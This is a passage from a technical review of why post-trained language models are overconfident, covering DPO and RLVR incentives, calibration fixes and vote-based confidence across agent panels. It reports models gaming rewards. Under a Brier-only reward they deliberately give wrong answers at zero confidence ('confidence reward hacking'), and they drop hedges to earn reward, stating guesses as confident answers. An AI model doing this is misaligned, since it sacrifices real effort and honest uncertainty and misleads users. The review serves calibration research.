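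$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \text{constant}, \quad \text{where } \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

The rewards come from comparisons. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If they prefer A 70% of the time, the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. The optimal policy then has

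$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\, e^{0.847/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses the same probability, the ratio is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,784 to 1. The policy produces A about 99.98% of the time, even though 30% of people prefer B. The table gives the results for other values.

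| Share of people who prefer A | Policy's share for A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Only $\beta = 1$ reproduces the split among people. The reference model makes little difference when $\beta$ is small. If it had given A only 10% and B 90%, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would still choose A 99.8% of the time in the 70–30 case. This calculation assumes a perfectly accurate reward model, so collecting more comparisons would not change the result.

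Real training is less extreme because it usually stops before the optimum. A value of $\beta$ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The formula describes how often a model produces a response, not how likely that response is to be correct. For a panel made up of copies of one model, the formula predicts vote shares close to 100% on questions where people's preferences were divided.

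Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this effect, which they call preference collapse, carries over to multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with new pairs of responses, and then with the options A, B, C and D. It therefore strongly favours one option whether or not that option is correct.

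Four models with seven or eight billion parameters, three tuned with DPO and one with RLHF, had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.14 and 0.20 on questions from MMLU and two other sets about medicine and elementary science. On a separate set of school science questions, the ECE was lower, between 0.09 and 0.13. In the model examined most closely, a DPO-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was well below confidence.

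These results are consistent with the argument but don't show that preference collapse causes the overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues picked the four models partly because they were poorly calibrated. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests and had no clear set of intermediate versions to compare. A biased reward or biased raters would also produce high ECE after DPO. In the Tülu 3 models, supervised fine-tuning raised the error rate among confident answers about as much as DPO did, which preference collapse cannot explain. A more direct test would train the same model on the same comparisons with several values of $\beta$ and check whether overconfidence grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

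### How people judge hedged answers

Leng and colleagues point out that the datasets for training reward models generally contain no confidence scores. A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores must therefore come from something else it has learned, plausibly the wording of the responses people chose.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) examined preference datasets used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) had models write responses that were more or less assertive, and found that annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive ones. A confident wrong answer may therefore be rated higher both for its style and for seeming accurate. The same paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes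 models disproportionately more assertive.

People may be less likely to accept an AI's statement when it is hedged, even if the statement is correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's statements. When the experimenters hedged only the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which statements were hedged, some correct ones were hedged too. People accepted 49% of these, compared with 87% of correct statements without hedges, but the differences in this condition were not statistically significant. The participants were also deciding whether to rely on a statement, whereas raters choose the better of two responses. But a rater who reacted the same way would mark a correct answer down for hedging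 and would have little reason to mark a wrong answer up for it.

Raters' dislike of hedged answers may be partly reasonable. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a rater who can't check the facts has reason to prefer an unhedged answer. But when developers use that preference as a training signal, a model can earn more reward by dropping the hedge without changing the answer. The more a model does this, the less useful its hedges are for identifying its errors.

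The models in *Wrong with Confidence* behaved as this account would predict. They gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When they answered questions that left out necessary information, they were wrong 52% of the time, but only 27 of 471 answers pointed out the gap or stated an assumption first. These are measurements on finished models, so they cannot establish that raters' preferences caused the behaviour. The models could have learned to present guesses as ordinary answers from any training that rewards guessing.

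### Rewards for correctness alone

RLVR is such a reward. In its basic form, it gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) analyses a more general scheme with one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is better than abstaining when

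$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $\lambda = 100$ when it is more than 99% likely. Basic RLVR has $\lambda = 0$, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

A reward for correctness also encourages a model to make the same guess every time. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time, and the model has no way of telling which applies. If it answers A with probability $c$, its expected reward is

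$$0.7c + 0.3(1-c) = 0.3 + 0.4c,$$

which is highest at $c = 1$. Always answering A earns 0.70, while answering A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. The cross-entropy loss used to train base models is lowest at $c = 0.7$. Unlike that loss, a reward for correctness is not a proper scoring rule for the model's answer probabilities. If RLVR reached its optimum here, repeated samples would agree every time on an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

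*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a more general version of the argument. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the response probabilities, so it is highest when a single correct response has all the probability. The paper says that every optimum has this form. That is too strong, because a model could divide its probability among several correct responses and achieve the same expected accuracy. In either case, the reward does nothing to preserve uncertainty. Certainty does no harm on training questions the model has learned to answer correctly, but it becomes overconfidence on new questions, where the model can be just as certain while being right less often.

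In the paper's experiment with Qwen3 8B, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence differed little between answers. The calibration errors given earlier, 0.312 and 0.362, come from a variant of the ECE that includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The paper's table lists them as averages over five maths benchmarks. Over the same benchmarks, the ordinary ECE based on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

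Average confidence above 0.98 and the paper's reported accuracy of 42.5% on the 2024 competition would give an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.37. The confidence curve and the table probably use different measures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by contrast, RLVR preserved existing overconfidence. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before training. The models assigned their final answer a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and the task. Confidence could therefore barely rise during GRPO training, and the ECE fell in all twelve comparisons because accuracy improved.

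To see why the probabilities were so high, the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer. The models switched to the opposite answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So after a chain of thought, the probability of the answer token mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning states its conclusion, and is a weak indicator of whether the conclusion is right.

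Xie and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning could produce such extreme values. Each update raises the probability of responses that scored above average, even if only slightly, and many updates in the same direction push it towards certainty. Their results for Qwen3 4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, look like the result of this process. On trivia questions, a version of P(True) was below 0.1 for 25% of the model's answers, between 0.1 and 0.9 for about 6%, and at least 0.9 for 69%, although the model answered only 54% of the questions correctly. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% of answers fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The cause remains an inference, because there was no version of the model from before its reinforcement learning to compare with.

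### Human preference or reward optimization

Preference collapse can happen whether the reward comes from human raters or an automatic check. In both cases, expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so maximising it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. The KL term is the part of the objective that counteracts this. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* left the term out of its GRPO training and describes omitting it as common practice.

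The experiments also suggest that training can raise a model's confidence without human preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, the reward came entirely from checking answers, and confidence still rose. The model's stated confidence probably rose too, although the reward never scored it. Over the five benchmarks, the sum of accuracy and ECE for stated confidence rose from 90% to 95%, while the AUROC for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The experiment by Xie and colleagues gives only indirect support. DPO and GRPO left copies of one model about equally miscalibrated, but neither method made calibration worse than it had been at the start.

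Human preference itself seems to reward sounding sure. An automatic check that scores only the final answer gives no credit for leaving out a hedge or claiming a confidence of 10 out of 10, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues and Leng and colleagues tested often did. In the PPO experiment, with the same algorithm and reward model, stated confidence rose to its ceiling only when the training prompts included a request to state confidence.

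Most likely, then, optimizing almost any reward can make a model's answers too uniform, and preference data also pushes the model towards confident wording. The experimental evidence for the first claim is weaker than the mathematical argument, because the Qwen3 models in the RLVR experiments had already gone through post-training and were overconfident from the start. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model on human preferences and another on an automatic check, using the same algorithm and KL penalty for both. None of these studies made that comparison.

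## Making a single model better calibrated

A panel of agents uses more computation than one model, so it is worth using only if its confidence is better calibrated than that of a single model repaired with less computation. Some repairs change how the model is trained, which requires access to its weights. Others work on a model that is already trained, and some of these need only an ordinary text interface.

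| Remedy | Access to the model | Questions with known answers | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward in preference training | Weights | No, only preference pairs | None |
| Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions | Weights | Yes | None |
| Rewarding honest confidence during RLVR | Weights | Yes | A few tokens |
| Training a separate confidence predictor | Internal activations | Yes | Very little |
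| Presenting the answer as the user's | Text only | No | One call |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | No | Several calls |
| Post-hoc scaling | Any confidence score | Yes | None |

### Correcting the reward in preference training

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high stated confidence, proposed two corrections to PPO training. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They take pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and attach a random high and a random low confidence score to each. They then fine-tune the existing reward model $R$ to minimise

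$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term shrinks as high confidence earns a chosen response more than low confidence does. The second shrinks as low confidence earns a rejected response more. PPO then runs as usual with the corrected reward model.

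The second method, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (between 0 and 1) from the response, scores what is left as $\hat{r}$, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of earlier scores. The reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + w(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5), \quad \text{with } w = 2.$$

Suppose the average score is 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a response scoring 2 earns 2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.8, and one scoring 0 earns 0 − 2 × 1 × 0.4 = −0.8. At a confidence of 0.1, the same responses earn 1.2 and 0.8. Higher confidence therefore increases what an above-average response earns and reduces what a below-average one earns. At zero confidence, every response earns the average.

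Neither method rewards the model for reporting its honest probability of being correct. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model maximises it by claiming full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. PPO-M also teaches the model only whether to raise or lower its confidence, not by how much. Both methods rely on the reward model to recognise good answers.

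PPO-M and PPO-C still reduced overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.222 after PPO with confidence prompts and the uncorrected reward model. PPO-M lowered this to 0.121 and PPO-C to 0.046, while accuracy stayed within a percentage point. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C, just short of its value before PPO (0.59).

The training prompts were general, so the benchmarks test transfer to other kinds of question, and the results were uneven. When the model answered GSM8K questions without written reasoning, it was right about 11% of the time, and the ECE stayed above 0.80 with both methods. Across all six datasets in this setting, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61. Both methods mostly lower the model's stated confidence and do little to help it recognise its own errors.

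### Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

Xiao and colleagues proposed calibration-aware fine-tuning, which starts from a finished preference-tuned model. They trained four such models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, applying the cross-entropy loss, a proper scoring rule, only to the answer letter. The models' ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and their accuracy rose by one to four points. The table compares this method with temperature scaling fitted on labelled questions. Its last three columns cover school science questions from a dataset that neither method used for fitting.

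| Model | ECE before | After scaling | After fine-tuning | Science, before | Science, after scaling | Science, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

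Fine-tuning did better than scaling on familiar questions in every case. On the science questions, scaling did slightly better for two models and clearly worse for the other two. The science questions are a mild test of transfer, since they were also multiple-choice.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that accuracy and calibration conflict beyond a certain accuracy. They define this threshold as the accuracy of the most accurate model with zero ECE. By definition, any model above it has some calibration error, but this does not show where the threshold lies. It could be 100%, because a model that is always right and always certain is perfectly calibrated. A less accurate model can also reach zero ECE by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

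Their experimental evidence comes from a second version of the method, which also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised accuracy to 60–85%, with an ECE of 5–10%. This result is consistent with the claim, but also with ordinary overfitting to 3,000 questions. The extra accuracy did not carry over to the science questions, where the two versions were within 1.5 points of each other.

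### Rewards that score confidence

RLVR can also reward confidence directly. In a scheme known as RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced, the model states a confidence $c$ with its answer and earns

$$z - (z - c)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the Brier penalty averages $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

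$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $c = p$. With a 70% chance of being right, a model earns 0.49 on average by saying 70%, 0.45 by saying 50% and 0.40 by saying 100%. An honest model earns $p^2$, so it also gains by answering as well as it can.

The correctness term is essential because the Brier penalty alone can reward wrong answers. Under that penalty, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being correct gets $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 at 70%. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets the maximum reward of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and test whether it happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct after training with four rewards. The first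 three accuracy columns are for HotpotQA questions with two source passages removed at random, and the last is for the easier part of DeepMath, a maths dataset.

| Reward | Expected reward when honest | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty only | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
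| Correctness minus Brier penalty | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | $2p^2 - p$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The last reward makes an honest attempt worse than a deliberate failure whenever $p$ is below 50%. As expected, accuracy on HotpotQA fell proportionally most on hard questions. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the incentive does not always lower accuracy. On BigMath, another maths set, accuracy on hard problems was 32% whether the reward used correctness alone or the doubled penalty.

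Tan and colleagues also derived a family of rewards that make honesty and best effort optimal but punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. A designer can use these to push a model towards caution, and in most tests the models moved in the intended direction. However, the reward that most strongly favoured caution lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. After training, the model made confident errors less than a tenth as often, with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

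### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Other experiments found that RLCR lowers accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3 8B averaged 60.4% on five maths benchmarks after plain GRPO training and 56.5% after RLCR. The plain GRPO model scored only 57.4% in the run that measured stated confidence, so asking the model to state its confidence may explain much of the gap. The paper attributes the drop to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a weight update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

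The paper's remedy, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the part it applies to. DCPO rewards the reasoning when the answer is right. It rewards the confidence more the closer it is to a target, which combines whether that answer is right with the share of right answers among all those sampled for the question. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for stated confidence after plain GRPO.

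DCPO measures closeness by the absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of its attempts, cannot tell which attempts are right, and its target weights the two parts equally. The target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The average difference is smallest when the model states 85% confidence, so the reward still favours some overconfidence.

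Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, separated the two tasks completely. They trained a small network to predict correctness from the language model's hidden states, its internal activations while it writes. The network learned from the responses and correctness checks that RLVR already produces. They did not change the language model's training, so its accuracy stayed the same. On five maths benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this predictor had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR and 0.139 and 0.831 for DCPO.

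In the same tests, RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate than the model with the separate predictor, and DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate. The DCPO paper had found no such loss of accuracy with the same model, training problems and benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so a difference of a few points is hard to confirm.

Rewarding stated confidence is also limited because the training learns only from confidence values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out. For example, if a model never states 40% confidence, training cannot reward it for doing so. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that even models trained with RLCR or DCPO effectively used fewer than ten values, so right and wrong answers often had the same confidence value.

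Fan and colleagues' alternative, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and uses the first token's share of their combined probability as the confidence. This share can take any value between 0 and 1 and can be trained directly with a squared-error loss. They report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and code. Reading the confidence requires access to token probabilities.

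For questions with fixed options, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* applies a calibration loss only to the token that gives the answer. The loss pushes this token's probability towards 1 when the answer is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability when it is wrong. ECE was 3 to 8 points lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve comparisons, half of them on datasets not used in training. Accuracy changed by −2.7 to +2.4 points. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead trains the model to rank right answers above wrong ones, and reports accuracy at least as high as GRPO's.

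### From maths to other questions

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on maths problems and then tested them on general reasoning and factual questions. The table gives their averages for Qwen3 8B. The separate estimator is a model trained to predict whether the main model's responses are correct.

| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Other: accuracy | Other: AUROC | Other: ECE |
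|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| RLVR, separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The separate estimator was among the best at ranking maths answers but did little better than chance on the other questions. RLCR and RL-ARC kept more of their advantage. With the older Qwen2.5 7B, however, no method had an AUROC above 0.54 on the other questions, although RL-ARC's ECE was 0.16. Separate predictors do not always transfer worse. Ni and colleagues found that their predictor's lead over RLCR and DCPO grew when they moved from maths to factual questions.

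RL-ARC owes part of its low ECE to a bias towards caution. It asks for a second confidence, in the reasoning, and adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. After a right answer, the penalty is the squared difference between the two confidences. After a wrong answer, it is the square of the confidence in the reasoning. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence to state in an answer is

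$$c = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)},$$

which is 58% when the true chance is 70%. Understating confidence reduces the error of a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

### Remedies without retraining

The easiest fix exploits ownership bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the model's answer in the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. The table shows averages over six instruct models on MMLU, where the models rated all four options of each question.

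| Confidence measure | ECE, answer as the model's | ECE, answer as the user's | Brier, answer as the model's | Brier, answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor. One option in four is right, so a model that rated every option at 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Of the three measures, only phrases did better than that, and only slightly. The effect also varied by model. With phrases, Qwen3 30B's ECE fell from 0.567 to 0.131, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 0.451 to 0.426.

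The prompt, which has no fitted parameters, also improved calibration on other kinds of question. Depending on the measure, the average ECE fell by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K, by 0.06 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA and by 0.06 to 0.18 on MMLU questions without listed options. With GPT-5.2 on ordinary MMLU, it fell by 0.08 to 0.11.

Post-hoc scaling needs labelled questions but no extra model calls. It relies on the relation between confidence and accuracy staying the same on new questions, which may be why it helped OLMo 2 7B so little on the science questions. It also leaves the ranking of answers almost unchanged.

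Repeated sampling can improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Ni and colleagues drew ten responses per question from a GRPO-trained Qwen3 8B and used their agreement as the confidence. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, this gave an ECE of 0.026 and an AUROC of 0.945. On a harder 2025 competition, the AUROC was still 0.869, but the ECE was 0.257 because average confidence was 60% and accuracy only 35%. Agreement is less useful when a model repeats the same false fact, as Huang and colleagues found with instruct models. Ten samples take roughly as much compute as one answer from each of ten agents, so a panel of that size should be compared with repeated sampling, preferably after scaling both sets of confidence scores on the same labelled questions.

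## Turning the spread of answers into a probability

An answer's share of a panel's votes can be higher or lower than the probability that it is correct, depending on how accurate the agents are and how often they make the same mistakes. That probability is easiest to calculate if the agents err independently.

### What a vote implies if agents err independently

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Three say yes and two say no. The probability of those votes is proportional to $0.7^3 \times 0.3^2$ if yes is right and to $0.3^3 \times 0.7^2$ if no is right. The ratio is 7 to 3, so yes has a 70% chance of being right. In general, if $k$ of $n$ agents choose the majority answer and each agent has accuracy $a$, the odds that the majority is right are

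$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{k-(n-k)}.$$

Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so a 3–2 vote gives the same odds as one agent's answer. A 4–1 vote gives odds of $(7/3)^3$, about 12.7 to 1, and a 5–0 vote gives about 69 to 1.

| Vote | Vote share | Implied probability, agents 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 77% | 93% | 99.9% |
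| 5–0 | 100% | 88% | 99% | 99.998% |

If the agents are 70% accurate, the vote share is mostly too low. It would average 75%, while the majority would be right 84% of the time, and the ECE would be about 0.10. If the agents are 60% accurate, the vote share is right for a 3–2 vote but too high for 4–1 and 5–0 votes. Turning votes into probabilities therefore requires some knowledge of the agents' accuracy, which has to come from questions with known answers.

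### More than two possible answers

On a question with four options, agents who are right 70% of the time and spread their errors evenly choose each wrong option 10% of the time. Each vote for an option then multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If option $j$ has $n_j$ votes, its probability is

$$P(j) = \frac{7^{n_j}}{\sum_i 7^{n_i}},$$

where the sum covers all four options, including those without votes. A 3–1–1 split gives the leading option $343/(343+7+7+1)$, or 96%. A 3–2 split gives it $343/(343+49+1+1)$, or 87%, although the vote share is 60% in both cases. A rival with two votes is a more serious competitor than two rivals with one vote each.

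Entropy is a common way to summarise the whole distribution of votes. If answer $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the votes, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

It is zero when all agents agree and grows as the votes spread over more answers. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Split | Vote share | Entropy | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 0 | 99.98% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 0.50 | 99.6% |
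| 3–2 | 60% | 0.67 | 87% |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 0.95 | 96% |
| 2–2–1 | 40% | 1.05 | 46% |
| 2–1–1–1 | 40% | 1.33 | 70% |

Entropy distinguishes splits that have the same vote share, but here it ranks them in the wrong order. Entropy is higher for 3–1–1 than for 3–2, which suggests less certainty, but the calculation gives 3–1–1 a higher probability of being right. The calculation assumes that errors are evenly spread. If every error fell on one tempting wrong option, a 3–2 split would imply only a 70% chance of being right, as on a yes-or-no question. Entropy's order would be correct if scattered votes meant that the agents were guessing and a two-way split meant that they had narrowed the answer to two candidates. Labelled questions can show which pattern holds for a panel, provided the system records the full split.

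### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes on open questions requires deciding which answers are the same. Suppose five agents are asked when the United States entered the Second World War, and they answer "1941", "In 1941", "The US entered in 1941", "1942" and "It was 1942". All five strings differ, so each gets 20% of the vote and the entropy is 1.61. Grouped by meaning, the answers split 3–2 and the entropy is 0.67. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that different wordings of the same answer also inflate the entropy of token probabilities.

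Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning. A language model or a smaller classifier compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, or its share of the samples when token probabilities are unavailable. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. For example, "December 1941" implies "1941" but not the reverse, so requiring implication in both directions would separate these answers even when both are right.

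### Copies of one model

The formulas above assume that every question is equally hard for the agents. Repeated samples from one model are independent draws, but the model is far more reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose its samples are right 95% of the time on half of yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the probability that the majority answer is correct, given how the votes split, is usually different from what the formulas predict.

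| Vote | Implied probability, 70% accurate on every question | Implied probability, 95% on half and 45% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70% | 47% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 61% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 94% |

Close votes come mostly from the hard half, where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. More samples would not fix this, because with hundreds of them the wrong answer would get about 55% of the votes on the hard half and almost always win.

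The vote share of a panel of copies thus estimates the model's own sampling confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be inflated in many post-trained models. Adding copies makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the overconfidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. In a graduate computer-science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. If errors had been independent, an answer with 40 of the 50 votes would almost certainly have been right.

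The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than the larger model on the same questions (52% against 48%), gave less consistent answers, and had a lower ECE (0.30 against 0.41). Some of the questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make the error rates look higher than they are.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority vote stayed with the same content on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. If every member of a panel saw the same order, this preference for a position would look like agreement about the answer.

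### Why different models help, and how much

Different models have different training data and different weaknesses, so one may know what another gets wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, this happens at a rate of

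$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 9% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they are both wrong on 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 25% reduces it to 13.0%. A more diverse second model therefore helps little if it is also less accurate.

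Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations used in this example. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims by applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

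Studies of the models' actual answers also find that errors coincide far more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct.

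| Study | Models and questions | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pairs among 71 models, four options | Same wrong answer in 60% of cases where both were wrong | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | Pairs among 349 models, mostly ten options | Same wrong answer in 42% of such cases | 13% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | Same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions that both got wrong | 38% |
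| Kohli | Nine models, 1,000 sentence pairs | All nine wrong on 51 pairs | Fewer than 1 |

Kim and colleagues found that two models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. Panels made up of the best available models are therefore likely to share more errors. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs had divided the human annotators, so some of these errors are judgments that a sizeable minority of people shared.

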